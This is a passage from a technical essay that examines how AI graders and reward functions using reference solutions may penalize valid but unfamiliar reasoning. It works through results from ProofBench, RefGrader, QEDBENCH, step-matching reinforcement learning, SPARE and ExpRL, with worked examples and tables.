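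The size of the penalty also depends heavily on the choice of divergence. In *Chasing Consistency* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, the score used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares one list directly with the other instead of with their average. The same swap then gives

$$D_{KL} = \frac{1}{7}\log\frac{1}{4} + \frac{4}{7}\log 4 = \frac{3}{7}\log 4$$

and the score falls to 14 with base-2 logarithms or 41 with natural ones. In 2025, Wang and colleagues rejected the Jensen–Shannon divergence because it tends to smooth over subtle but critical mismatches. In 2026 they adopted it because it is bounded and more stable. For valid alternatives the change was an improvement, since it made the same harmless difference much cheaper.

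The earlier version also includes a likely case of the penalty. GPT-4 scored 50.35 on 1-hop chains, while the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 57.28. Wang and colleagues read the answers and found that GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to write short sentences that closely followed the template, while GPT-4 more often qualified its answers. Asked about a claim that 75% of the planets are mainly made of rock, GPT-4 replied that the context gave no data to support it. Wang and colleagues call this reasonable and cautious, and say that GPT-4 lost points because it differed from the expected responses in style and meaning. The 1-hop numbers are hard to interpret for the reason given above, but the explanation matters because it comes from the score's own designers. In the 2026 version, they concede that the score "may prefer some reasoning styles over other equally valid ones".

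An unfamiliar method can still get an Alignment Score of 100 if its steps are related in the same pattern as the reference's, because the formula doesn't use the steps' content. The score penalizes arguments with a different structure. If the reference derives each step from the one before, for example, a solution that gathers separate facts and combines them at the end will probably lose marks, even if it uses much the same science.

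### Asking for less resemblance

Two designs from 2026 keep a reference but require less similarity to it. HCRS checks for required assertions, which are intermediate statements a solution must make to reach its answer. CausalOPD compares a solution path with a gold chain (a trusted worked solution) and fails the path only for a confirmed contradiction. In the lamp problem from the first section, the reference was "Half of 48 is 24. 48 plus 24 is 72." Suppose the required assertions are 24 and 72. Each design's principle would treat some possible answers as follows.

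| Answer | Required assertions | Contradictions only |
|---|---|---|
| "48 plus 24 is 72. Half of 48 is 24." | pass | pass |
| "48 times 1.5 is 72." | fail | pass |
| "Half of 48 is 24. 48 plus 24 is 62." | fail | fail |
| "Half of 48 is 34. 48 plus 34 is 72." | fail | fail |
| "The answer is 72." | fail | pass |

Both principles allow extra steps and steps in any order. Like other checkpoints, required assertions still reject a correct solution that bypasses one, as the second row shows. Requiring only what every valid method must state would avoid this, but for the two proofs that *n*² + *n* is even, the list would contain only the conclusion, and the score would no longer check the reasoning.

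A rule that fails only steps that contradict the gold chain is the more tolerant of the two designs. It accepts both proofs because it treats a step missing from the gold chain as unknown instead of wrong. It may still fail valid solutions that seem to contradict the gold chain. For a falling stone, one solution may give the acceleration as 9.8 and another as −9.8 because they take opposite directions as positive. Two algebraic solutions may use *x* for different quantities. A proof by contradiction that *n*² + *n* is even begins "Suppose that *n*² + *n* is odd", which contradicts the gold chain.

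None of these is a real contradiction, and a checker that reads each statement in context should pass them all. A checker that compares isolated sentences, as a natural language inference model usually does, could easily fail them. The score therefore depends heavily on how the checker confirms a contradiction. A mistake in the gold chain is harder to handle, because a correct path really does contradict it.

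Because of this tolerance, incomplete reasoning can get credit it doesn't deserve. "The answer is 72" contradicts nothing, and neither does a long proof that leaves out its hardest step, so a check for contradictions alone would not catch these gaps. Such gaps were common, at least in the models of 2022. In Golovneva and colleagues' human-judged data, a missing step was the most frequent error in all five data sets and affected 396 of the 965 chains.

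## Olympiad proofs: grading with reference solutions and marking schemes

The International Mathematical Olympiad and similar competitions grade proofs on a scale from 0 to 7. Many of their problems have no final answer to check, so the grade depends entirely on the argument. A marking scheme assigns points to each part of a solution, so a proof that leaves out a 2-point step loses 2 points. A grader who knows only the official solution may struggle to grade a proof that takes another route, especially an unfinished one.

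*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProofBench, a dataset built to find out what an AI grader needs. It has 145 problems from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025, and 435 proofs, one per problem from each of OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

Experts with competition experience graded the proofs. They had reference solutions and a marking scheme for each problem, but they were told to use the scheme as a guide to the expected path and to give proper credit to other valid methods. Two or more experts graded 41% of the proofs, and they agreed to within one point on 87.5% of these.

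Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the marking schemes from the reference solutions. Each scheme lists the steps that earn points, observations that earn nothing, and deductions for typical mistakes. One problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) concerns a polynomial with no repeated roots. Every polynomial of a certain lower degree that divides it has at least one zero coefficient, and the task is to prove that some root is not real. The scheme awards points as follows.

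| Step | Points |
|---|---|
| Reduce the problem to a simpler case | 1 |
| Use the pigeonhole principle to show that two of the divisors have a zero coefficient in the same position | 2 |
| Deduce that a smaller polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row | 2 |
| Prove that such a polynomial cannot have only distinct real roots | 2 |

The scheme allows a second method only where the reference solution contains one. The last step can earn full marks with either Rolle's theorem or Descartes' rule of signs because the reference solution includes both proofs. The scheme gives no alternative for the pigeonhole step, so a grader who applied it literally would take those 2 points off a complete proof that never used the pigeonhole principle.

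### What the reference and the scheme add

Ma and colleagues had six models grade the proofs with different amounts of context. The table shows the results for two of the models. "Error" is the average distance from the experts' grade, in points out of 7. "Bias" is the average signed difference, so a positive number means the model's grades were too high on average.

| Context | o3 error | o3 bias | Gemini 2.5 Pro error | Gemini 2.5 Pro bias |
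|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem and proof only | 1.680 | +0.924 | 2.107 | +1.496 |
| Reference solution | 1.330 | +0.478 | 1.910 | +1.285 |
| Marking scheme | 1.069 | −0.381 | 1.142 | +0.151 |
| Both | 0.964 | −0.008 | 1.342 | +0.626 |

For o3, a reference solution reduced the error by about a fifth, and adding the marking scheme reduced it by a further quarter or more. The scheme helped more than the reference for all six models. For five of them, including Gemini, the error was lower with the scheme alone than with both.

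Without context, o3 mostly gave credit to proofs that didn't deserve it. Its grades were too high by an average of 1.7 points on proofs that experts had graded from 0 to 2. One proof for a 2022 problem from the Putnam, a North American university competition, relied on an inequality that fails for some of the numbers involved. o3 found the flaw and gave the proof 1 point when it had context, but called the proof essentially correct and gave it 7 points when it didn't.

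Good proofs also benefited when o3 had the reference solution and marking scheme. On proofs that experts had graded from 5 to 7, it gave 0.8 points more with them than without them, so together they made it less likely to reject good work, at least on average. That average can hide a penalty on the few proofs that use an unusual method, but anyone who claims that references harm correct solutions in general has to explain this result.

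The likely reason is that a grader that can't solve a problem can't judge how close a proof is to complete. Without context, o3 gave 1.4 points more than with it on problems it could not solve, and 0.9 points less on problems it could.

### Strict and flexible instructions

The most relevant test keeps the reference and marking scheme fixed and changes only the grader's instructions. The flexible prompt tells the grader to match the steps of a valid alternative proof to checkpoints with the same logical role, and not to deduct points merely because the proof uses different lemmas or a different order. The strict prompt tells the grader to follow the marking scheme. The table reports rank agreement as a version of Kendall's correlation, computed among the three proofs of each problem.

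| Grader | Error: flexible | Error: strict | Bias: flexible | Bias: strict | Rank agreement: flexible | Rank agreement: strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.964 | 1.095 | −0.008 | −0.304 | 0.502 | 0.457 |
| o4-mini | 1.367 | 1.266 | +0.762 | +0.396 | 0.476 | 0.443 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.342 | 1.231 | +0.626 | +0.316 | 0.529 | 0.475 |

The strict prompt made o3 less accurate and the other two models more accurate. Ma and colleagues suggest that a strong model can apply a scheme flexibly, while a weaker one needs firmer guidance. But the strict prompt lowered all three models' grades by similar amounts, between 0.30 and 0.37 points. Another, simpler explanation is that lower grades help a grader that is too generous and hurt one whose grades were already right on average.

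The rank agreement with the experts is more revealing, because it fell for all three. If the strict prompt had lowered every proof's score by the same amount, the order would have stayed the same, apart from ties at zero, so it must have lowered some scores more than others. A penalty on valid alternative solutions would reduce agreement in this way, since the experts had instructions to credit them.

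But other changes could have the same effect. An average drop of 0.296 points over 435 proofs is about 129 points in total. That total could come from 43 correct proofs losing 3 points each for using another method, or equally from 129 unfinished proofs losing 1 point each because the grader gave less partial credit. Most of the proofs were unfinished or wrong, and even the best model scored 6 or more on fewer than 30% of the problems. The rank agreement is also a coarse measure, because there are only three proofs per problem.

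The two prompts also differ in that only the flexible one includes rules about poorly justified steps, double-counting and wrong final answers. The paper describes the strict prompt as penalizing any deviation from the scheme, but the printed version contains no such instruction and states that the reference is not necessarily the only valid solution. A prompt that forbade other methods might have done more damage.

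In the first set of results, all six models gave higher grades, by between 0.31 and 0.82 points, when they had the reference solution as well as the marking scheme. Most of this increase came from the wording of the prompt. The prompt for the scheme alone told graders to follow it exactly, while the prompt for both used the flexible wording. When the strict wording is used with both, the grades are only 0.08 points higher than with the scheme alone for o3, 0.09 for o4-mini and 0.17 for Gemini.

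### Partial credit for another route

A grader who can follow a complete proof by another method can give it 7 points. Such a proof is harder to grade if it is unfinished, because the marking scheme may not assign points for the progress it makes.

The experts who reviewed the machine-written schemes reported that partial credit usually followed the steps of the official solution and overlooked other approaches that prove a weaker but still meaningful result. In their example, a problem from the 2024 United States Emergent Mathematicians Olympiad, the machine-written scheme gave points for steps of the official solution, while the competition's own scheme gave points according to how strong a bound the student had proved.

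Suppose a problem asks for a proof that some quantity is at least 100, and a student proves by an original method that it is at least 50. The student gets no points under a scheme that rewards only the steps of the official solution, and might get 2 under one that rewards weaker bounds proved by any method. Rewarding weaker results is fairer to unfamiliar work, but the scheme's author has to think of them in advance, and many proofs have no natural halfway result.

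Ma and colleagues also tested how much the choice of marking scheme matters. When they replaced the original schemes with new ones from the same model and prompt, o3's error rose from 0.964 to 1.156. With schemes that o3 had written, it rose to 1.196. The error with only a reference solution was 1.330. The original schemes lowered it by 0.366 points and the replacements by only 0.174 and 0.134, so more than half of the benefit depended on o3 having the same scheme as the experts.

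One reason is that the division of points is partly arbitrary. Two sensible schemes can give the same unfinished proof 2 points or 4, and the experts had the original scheme when they graded. Agreement on the ranking of the proofs fell less than agreement on the grades themselves. Rank agreement was 0.515 with the new Gemini schemes, slightly higher than with the originals, but it fell to 0.460 with o3's schemes.

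The experts saw the same reference and scheme as the AI grader and could also consult an AI-generated judgment. If these led them to undervalue progress by another method, an AI grader that did the same would look accurate, and the penalty would go undetected. Clear instructions to credit other methods make this less likely but don't rule it out.

### Where the best grader goes wrong

The final system, ProofGrader, has o3 grade each proof five times using the reference, the scheme and the flexible prompt, then takes the median. Its average error is 0.926 points. In another test, it had to choose the best of o3's 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. Experts gave its choices an average of 4.14 points, compared with 4.62 for the best possible choices and 2.48 for those of a grader that only labels proofs correct or incorrect.

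The error also depends on which proofs the system grades. On proofs from two much weaker models, ProofGrader's average error was only 0.431, because about 70% of those proofs deserved zero and were easy to recognize. A low average error is therefore weak evidence that a system grades correct proofs accurately, and even weaker evidence that it does so when those proofs are unusual.

ProofGrader graded 10.8% of the ProofBench proofs more than one point too high and 12.2% more than one point too low. Ma and colleagues read 50 proofs that at least two of the five runs misgraded by two points or more. Some grades were too high because the proof followed the structure of the marking scheme, with the expected lemmas and conclusion, although its central claim was false. The wrong near-copy from the lamp problem is a much simpler example of this.

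The grades that were too low had several causes:

- Some proofs began with a failed attempt and then started again. DeepSeek-R1's proof for a 2023 problem from the Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad did this. The experts graded the final argument, which was valid, but ProofGrader also counted the earlier mistakes.
- A single flaw sometimes cost points twice, once through missed checkpoints and once through a deduction.
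- A small slip could make everything after it look unproved. In a geometry problem from the 2023 USAMO, o3 had a valid approach with coordinates but mislabeled a point, and ProofGrader treated all the later relations between angles and lines as unjustified.

The list doesn't include using a different method, which is some evidence against a large penalty. But the penalty could be recorded as a different error. A grader that can't follow an unfamiliar step may report a "missing justification", and a reader who sorts errors by the grader's comments would put that error in the last group.

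The results are broken down by which model wrote the proof, but not by proof method. On average, o3's grades were almost exactly right, but they were 0.37 points too low on its own proofs and 0.31 points too high on Gemini's. An overall bias near zero could also hide a similar gap between proof methods.

### Choosing the closest reference

*RefGrader* tries to avoid the problem by finding a reference that suits each proof. The researchers collected solutions from AoPS, an online forum for competition mathematics, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade in five steps:

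1. Group the collected solutions by their main ideas, and keep the clearest short solution from each group.
2. Find the group closest to the proof.
3. Break that group's solution into main steps and smaller ones.
4. Divide 7 points among the main steps.
5. Look for errors in the proof and grade it.

Two solutions belong to the same group only if they use the same main ideas in the same order. Ten write-ups of one method therefore count as a single reference. This rule favors the diversity of references over their number, an approach the evidence from translation supports.

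The researchers tested the system on solutions to problems from 2025 in MathArena, a project in which human judges grade models' answers to recent competitions. They also used 90 Gemini solutions to problems from the IMO Shortlist, the pool from which the International Mathematical Olympiad picks its problems. The table shows the average error in points out of 7.

| Grading method | MathArena | IMO Shortlist |
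|---|---|---|
| Problem and proof only | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| Closest reference | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| Closest reference and a scheme built from it | 1.49 | 1.26 |
| The same, with more points for ideas that are hard to find | 1.33 | 1.19 |
| The same, with points for milestones | 1.26 | 1.20 |

A milestone here is an intermediate statement that a proof establishes and that appears in the reference solution, either directly or in an equivalent form. On MathArena, the matched reference alone reduced the error by only 0.05 points, and almost all of the improvement came from the marking scheme.

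Most of that improvement was in partial credit. Every version, including the one without a reference, was good at separating MathArena proofs worth 6 or 7 from the rest. The version without a reference was too generous to weak proofs, almost never giving them less than 3 points. This is fairly encouraging for complete solutions that use unfamiliar methods, since the grader seems able to recognize a finished proof without a reference. Unfinished solutions that use such methods are more likely to be penalized unfairly, because their grades depend most on a marking scheme based on a different solution.

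The matching step also has no option for a proof that is unlike all the existing groups, because its prompt requires the model to name one of them. The model first counts how many main steps agree from the beginning, then how many agree in the same order anywhere in the solution. If groups are still tied, it takes the one that comes first in the list. A proof with an entirely new method scores zero on both counts for every group, so under these rules the system would grade it against whichever reference came first.

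The rules for partial credit then favor proofs that follow the reference solution. The prompt for designing a plain scheme gives the example of a main step that is worth 2 points and has four parts, where a proof that completes two parts might earn 1 point. But an incomplete alternative to a main step gets no credit, even if it makes as much progress by a route of equal merit. Good matching makes this rule apply less often, but the rules still penalize an incomplete step that uses a method nobody posted on the forum.

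*RefGrader* also has nearly everything needed to measure the penalty directly. One could grade each correct proof twice, first against the closest group's solution and then against an equally correct solution from another group:

$$\text{penalty} = \text{average of } \left(g_{\text{closest}} - g_{\text{other}}\right)$$

Here *g* is the grade the proof receives with each reference. The proof is the same both times, so its quality, length and style cancel out. The researchers didn't compare any version that used a reference from another group, so their results can't show how much the matching itself helps.

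### When a proof contradicts the reference

In the last step, *RefGrader* checks the proof directly for errors and also flags any statement that contradicts the reference solution. It treats any such contradiction as an error in the proof at that point.

This is sound logic if the reference is correct and the two statements are about the same thing. Neither condition always holds. One problem from the 2025 USAMO fixes two positive integers *k* and *d* and asks for a proof that a threshold *N* exists. For every odd number *n* above *N*, the digits of *nᵏ* in base 2*n* must all be greater than *d*. The reference solution, which Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) print in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, uses

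$$N = 2^{k-1}(d+1)$$

A proof that uses twice this number is just as correct, because whatever holds for every odd *n* above the smaller threshold also holds above the larger one. But the grading prompt lists different numerical values for the same quantity as a kind of contradiction, so a grader who reads it literally would mark an error, while a careful grader would see that *N* is a free choice.

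The references may also contain mistakes. The paper describes them as correct, but the prompt for the first step says to keep any serious attempt from the forum, even one that may be incorrect. None of the five steps checks the solutions afterwards, and the grading prompt states that the reference is guaranteed to be correct. Unless someone already removed the incorrect solutions, one of them could be used to grade every proof in its group.

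How far to trust a contradiction depends on how often the proofs themselves are wrong. Let *s* be the share of wrong statements in the proofs, *d* the chance that a wrong statement contradicts the reference, and *r* the chance that a correct statement appears to contradict it. The probability that a contradiction really marks an error is

$$\frac{s\,d}{s\,d + (1-s)\,r}$$

Suppose *d* is 50% and *r* is 1%. If 30% of the statements are wrong, a contradiction marks a real error about 96% of the time. If only 2% are wrong, the figure falls to 51%. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. The rule becomes less reliable as models improve and make fewer errors, which is also when their unusual proofs are most likely to be worth reading. It would be safer to treat a contradiction as a reason to check both solutions.

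### False rejection in university mathematics

Olympiad problems are a narrow kind of mathematics. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) instead used 272 problems from advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses, with proofs from five models. The 48 expert graders were told to give full credit to any logically complete proof, even if its approach differed from the reference solution. Seven models then graded the same proofs using marking schemes that the experts had refined.

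The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, where a pass means a score of at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. DeepSeek-V3 came closest to that rate, with 72.2%, but it failed 12.3% of the proofs that the experts passed and passed 39.6% of those they failed. Out of 1,000 typical proofs, it would wrongly fail about 83 and wrongly pass about 128. These errors partly cancel, so its overall pass rate is close to the experts' even though about a fifth of its decisions are wrong.

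No judge falsely rejected proofs more often than DeepSeek-V3. The figures for GPT-5.2 Pro, which Gonzalez and colleagues consider the strongest judge, imply that it failed about 9% of the good proofs and passed 38% of the bad ones. Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8% of the bad ones. False credit was therefore the larger problem, as it was for o3 without context on ProofBench.

Gonzalez and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-V3's false rejections to a failure to generalize beyond standard proof templates. They also suggest that judges marked down correct algorithms for departing from familiar ones. Both explanations are guesses, because the study didn't compare usual methods with unusual ones. For complex analysis, where DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 graded about 0.15 lower than the experts, they suggest instead that experts accept standard steps a proof leaves implicit, while the judges require each one to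 be written out. That requirement can lower a proof's score even if it uses the textbook method.

One experiment tested a marking scheme that penalizes certain valid methods. GPT-5.2 Pro graded proofs once for general mathematical soundness and once under a course scheme, which penalizes advanced theorems that the proof doesn't derive. The correlation between its grades and the experts' hardly changed, from 0.69 to 0.67. Across the judges, the average grade for Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs fell from 0.957 to 0.926 under the course scheme. That is about 0.2 points on the olympiad scale, slightly less than the effect of the strict prompt on ProofBench. These small changes suggest that telling a judge to accept unfamiliar methods may not affect grades much either, although the course scheme concerned advanced theorems and not unusual methods in general.

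Gonzalez and colleagues concede that even their experts may have undercounted valid non-standard proofs. They don't report grades by solution method, and neither do Ma and colleagues, *RefGrader* or Ospanov and colleagues, so these four papers don't show how large the penalty is.

### Damaged copies of the reference

Ospanov and colleagues took the official solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USAMO and inserted errors, such as logical gaps and misapplied theorems, to bring each proof down to a chosen grade. Experts then graded the 48 resulting proofs. Every proof follows the reference solution's method, so the test can't detect whether a grader penalizes other methods. But it is well suited to detecting the opposite error, in which a grader gives too much credit to a wrong proof that closely resembles the reference.

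Ospanov and colleagues used a version of Cohen's kappa to measure agreement between graders, correcting for chance and counting large disagreements more heavily. A score of 1 means perfect agreement. Two experts scored 0.76. No model reached 0.70 when given the reference solution and marking scheme, and the best score without them was 0.53. Providing them helped on average, but GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B did better without them. The researchers found that such smaller models often failed to follow the reference and made things up instead.

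Three graders appear both in this study and in ProofBench. The table shows their bias when they had a reference and a scheme.

| Grader | Models' own proofs (ProofBench) | Damaged reference solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.30 | +0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.63 | +1.10 to +1.25 |
| GPT-4o | +1.82 | +3.06 |

All three graded the damaged copies more generously, but the errors in those copies were designed to be subtle and may have been harder to find. The effect of giving graders the reference and the scheme is more informative. It lowered the grades from all six models on ProofBench, but on the damaged copies it raised them for Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, both with and without extended thinking. Claude's bias went from −0.42 to +1.35 in one mode and from −0.61 to +1.18 in the other.

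One explanation is that the graders recognized most of the text from the reference and assumed the rest was sound. The two studies used different models and prompts, so this is only suggestive. But when a grader compares two equally good proofs, a bonus for resembling the reference has the same effect as a penalty for being unfamiliar.

To improve the grades, Ospanov and colleagues have a model write an argument for each grade from 0 to 7 and then repeatedly judge which is fairest, spending more effort on the promising ones. For Gemini 3 Pro, this raised agreement with the experts to 0.63, compared with 0.46 for a majority vote using ProofGrader's prompt, and cut the bias from +1.33 to +0.34. Both the arguments and the judgments compare the proof with the reference, so the method needs one.

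They also trained graders on flawed proofs that a language model had written. The model could closely paraphrase the reference for the parts meant to receive full marks, and it inserted errors in the other parts. After training on 200 such proofs, Qwen3.5-27B's agreement with the experts rose from 0.36 to 0.47 when it had the reference and the marking scheme. But in these proofs, the correct parts come from the reference and every substantive departure from it is an error. A grader could therefore learn either to find errors or to treat any departure from the reference as one. Adding correct proofs that use other methods to the training set would help teach it the difference.

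## Training a model to match an expert's steps

In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a problem several times, a program scores the attempts, and an update makes high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. If the program scores a valid proof too low because it is unfamiliar, the grade is wrong, and the update can also make the model less likely to write such proofs again.

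Supervised Reinforcement Learning, a method from Deng and colleagues, is a good test of this. The models improved even though their reward was the overlap ratio from the lamp problem, which is about as strict as a comparison can be.

### How step matching works

The "expert" here is another language model. DeepSeek-R1 wrote solutions to 1,000 hard problems, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote them as numbered steps with short titles. Training then goes as follows:

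1. The model receives a problem and the expert's steps up to some point.
2. It reasons privately for as long as it likes, then writes a single next step.
3. A program computes the overlap ratio between that step and the expert's. It ignores the private reasoning, and gives −1 if the format is wrong.
4. The model makes eight attempts at the same step, and the update compares their rewards.

A solution with *N* steps supplies *N* − 1 of these exercises.

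Leaving the reasoning unscored only partly protects unfamiliar methods. A model may calculate in its reasoning that 48 times 1.5 is 72, but it gets the full reward only if it then writes the expert's step, "Half of 48 is 24".

The expert's earlier steps also limit the alternatives. In the proof that *n*² + *n* is even, once the expert has factored it into *n*(*n* + 1), nearly any sensible next step is about consecutive numbers. The penalty therefore falls mainly on the first step and on later points where methods diverge. An unusual first step can't receive credit for leading to the right answer, because the exercise ends after that step.

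Deng and colleagues also found that the model learned better when the prompt included the title of the next step. A title such as "Coprime Pairs" reveals the method, so it probably prevents many accidental mismatches. But the model then practices carrying out a method more than choosing one.

### The update on the lamp problem

The update uses an algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares each attempt's reward *r* with the others in its group:

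$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes the model more likely to repeat an attempt when *A* is positive and less likely when *A* is negative. Here are the three lamp solutions, each treated as one step.

| Solution | Overlap reward | *A* | Outcome reward | *A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 1.0 | +0.89 | 1 | +0.71 |
| Wrong near-copy (62) | 0.9 | +0.51 | 0 | −1.41 |
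| Valid alternative | 0.4 | −1.40 | 1 | +0.71 |

Step matching makes the model more likely to write the incorrect step 48 + 24 = 62 and less likely to write the correct step 48 × 1.5 = 72. An outcome reward does the opposite.

These numbers depend on the rest of the group. If the valid alternative scores 0.4, its *A* is +1.73 when the other three attempts are poor and score 0.1, but −1.73 when they are near-copies of the expert's steps and score 0.9. So training may encourage an unusual solution early on, when most attempts look nothing like the expert's, and discourage the same solution later.

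Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the size of the gap. Rewards of 1.00, 0.99 and 0.94 produce the same three values of *A* as 1.0, 0.9 and 0.4. A more forgiving similarity measure therefore helps the alternative only if it changes the order or relative spacing of the rewards.

Deng and colleagues discard groups of attempts whose rewards are nearly equal, to avoid amplifying trivial differences. Training raised average accuracy from the original model's 24.6 to 27.6 with this filter, but only to 24.7 without it. The filter keeps the steps where attempts differ most in their resemblance to the expert's, and these may well include those where the model is choosing between methods.

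### Why the models still improved

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The averages below cover seven scores on four sets of competition-level mathematics problems.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6 |
| Imitating the expert's solutions word by word | 16.3 |
| Outcome reward | 24.5 |
| Overlap reward on the whole solution | 25.9 |
| Outcome reward, starting partway through the expert's solution | 26.6 |
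| Overlap reward on each step | 27.6 |
| Overlap reward on each step, then outcome reward | 28.3 |

The likely reason is that the training problems were too hard for an outcome reward to be of much use. If all eight attempts fail, every reward is zero and the update has nothing to prefer. When a model solves a problem on a fraction *p* of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in eight is

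$$1 - (1-p)^8$$

When *p* = 1%, only about 8% of groups give the model anything to learn from. Overlap rewards, however, nearly always differ between attempts. If a model can't solve a problem, it has no valid alternative to lose, so writing something closer to a correct step is usually an improvement.

However, this explanation doesn't require rewarding the model for resembling the expert. The 26.6 in the table belongs to R³, an earlier method that Deng and colleagues rebuilt for comparison. R³ starts the model near the end of the expert's solution, where success is easy, and gradually moves the starting point back. The reward depends only on the final answer, so a valid but unfamiliar ending earns full reward. R³'s gain was two thirds as large as the gain from step matching. *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (2026) develops a similar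 idea, varying how much of the reference the model receives as an opening.

The gap between R³ and step matching may be even smaller, because the seven scores printed for step matching average 26.9, not the reported 27.6. If the printed scores are right, step matching led R³ by only 0.3 points. The average would be 27.6 if the AMC23 test score, printed as 50.0, should have been 55.0.

Three of the seven scores also come from single runs on tests of 30 or 40 problems, where one problem is worth about three points. Three others average 32 attempts per problem and are much steadier. The mean of those three is 22.4 for the original model, 23.5 with outcome reward, 23.9 with step matching, and 24.7 with step matching followed by outcome reward. By this measure step matching still helps, especially before outcome reward, but used alone it is barely better than outcome reward.

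With a 3-billion-parameter model, the average over the seven scores rose from 16.4 to 17.7 with outcome reward and 19.5 with the two-stage training.

The results in software were clearer. Deng and colleagues took 5,000 successful bug-fixing sessions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and cut them into 134,000 steps. The reward compared only the model's command in each step with Claude's. When the trained model was told which files to repair, it fixed 14.8% of the bugs in a standard test, up from 5.8% before training. When it had to find the files itself, it fixed 8.6%, up from 3.2%. SWE-Gym-7B, which another team had trained by imitation from the same starting model, fixed 8.4% when told the files and 4.2% when not, though it had learned from different sessions.

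None of these experiments measured how many solution methods a model used before and after training, and that number can fall even as accuracy rises. The models were also small, with 3 or 7 billion parameters. A stronger model that already knows several methods could lose more of them.

### Labeling steps by meaning

*SPARE* (Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, 2026) uses a language model to compare solutions, so that differences in wording are allowed. The model takes the question, a reference solution and the solution to be checked as input. For each step of the solution being checked, it explains its judgment, lists the parts of the reference or question that the step corresponds to, and labels the step correct or incorrect. A step may correspond to several reference steps, so a solution is not penalized for combining two of them into one. *SPARE* then uses the labels to train a process reward model,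 which scores new solutions without a reference.

Rizvi and colleagues state that their method does not penalize valid alternative paths, but their prompt in the extended version of *SPARE* (2025) is less clear. They instruct the grader to mark a step incorrect if it "doesn't match or is factually incorrect" with respect to the reference and the question. However, the error category "No Step Match" covers only steps that match nothing in the reference and can't be inferred from the question.

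Under that definition, "48 times 1.5 is 72" should pass, because the question supports it. The second proof that *n*² + *n* is even is more likely to fail, because its key fact about odd and even squares appears neither in the problem nor in the factoring proof. A literal grader would reject it, though a sensible one would accept it. In the only graded example published with the prompt, a step with no match passes, but it is just a vague remark about who does the washing up.

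To test the labels, Rizvi and colleagues labeled the steps of 56 solutions to MATH problems by hand. They compared their method with one that uses only the final answer, not a reference solution. This second method has a model finish the solution several times from a given step and counts how often the answer is correct. The two methods were about equally accurate, at 76.2% and 76.4%, but made opposite errors.

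| Correct steps wrongly marked incorrect | Compared with a reference | Judged by trial completions |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that need at most one other step to judge | 16% | 33% |
| Steps that need several | 19% | 49% |

The method with a reference solution rejected far fewer correct steps, probably because a weak model often fails to finish a solution that began well. However, the sample is small. The first row also apparently includes the steps with no match in the reference, so the table doesn't show how often those steps lost credit.

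False credit was again the larger problem. On ProcessBench, which tests how well models find wrong steps, a 3-billion-parameter reward model trained on these labels accepted 84% to 89% of correct solutions in three sets of problems, but located the first error in only 11% to 16% of flawed ones. A larger model trained on human labels accepted about as many correct solutions and located the first error in 30% to 48% of flawed ones.

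The practical gain was modest. When Rizvi and colleagues used a reward model to weight a vote among 256 solutions per problem, accuracy on MATH was 32.4%, compared with 31.2% with a reward model trained on final answers and 30.5% with an unweighted vote. Labeling with a reference also used less than half as many tokens as labeling with trial completions.

### Follow-ups in 2026

*DeepTool* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) keeps the overlap ratio and trains models to solve mathematics problems by writing and running short programs. It gives the model the expert's earlier steps and rewards each program for its overlap with the expert's, without scoring the model's thinking. After this stage, average accuracy over seven tests rose from 43.8 to 48.6 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 46.4 to 49.4 for Qwen3-4B. He and colleagues argue that the model is free to think in any way that leads to the correct result,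 but the reward compares the text of the programs, not their results. For example, "sum(range(1, 101))" and "100 * 101 // 2" look quite different, though both give 5050.

Comparing text can just as easily reward a wrong step. *RMSWeb* (2026), which trains models to use websites, points out that the inputs "100" and "1000" are nearly identical as text. Their character overlap is 2 × 3 / 7, or 0.86. *RMSWeb* therefore first checks whether two actions are of the same type, then whether the important part matches, such as the button or the destination.

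*ExpRL* (Xiang, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as a judge, which sees the reference and rates each attempt from 1 to 5. The model being trained never sees the reference. The judge rates whole solutions in one version and rates them as they develop in another. The paper's prompt for single steps allows a different approach only if it "explicitly supports the same necessary intermediate claims". These claims are like the required assertions discussed earlier, except that the judge decides which ones are necessary.

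The reference made the judge much more accurate on mathematics problems. Xiang and colleagues averaged the rates at which the judge accepted wrong solutions and rejected correct ones. For a 4-billion-parameter judge, the average was 17.8% with the right reference, 39.2% with none and 50.4% with a reference for a different problem. As with olympiad proofs, taking the reference away from a weak grader would probably hurt more correct solutions than it helped. For computer programs, the reference made almost no difference.

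Training with judged rewards also prepared a model well for later training on final answers. After both stages, the model averaged 51.9% accuracy on four competition tests when the judge had rated whole solutions and 51.3% when it had rated partial ones. It averaged 48.2% when both stages used outcome reward.

The first-stage results are some evidence against a severe loss of methods. The chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts averaged 71.0% and 70.3% for the two judged versions, up from 68.4% before training. This figure would have tended to fall if the model had forgotten the only methods that worked on some problems, and it fell to 30.0% when the model only imitated the references. But the figure can also rise because a model gets better at one method.

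### Full marks for reaching the goal

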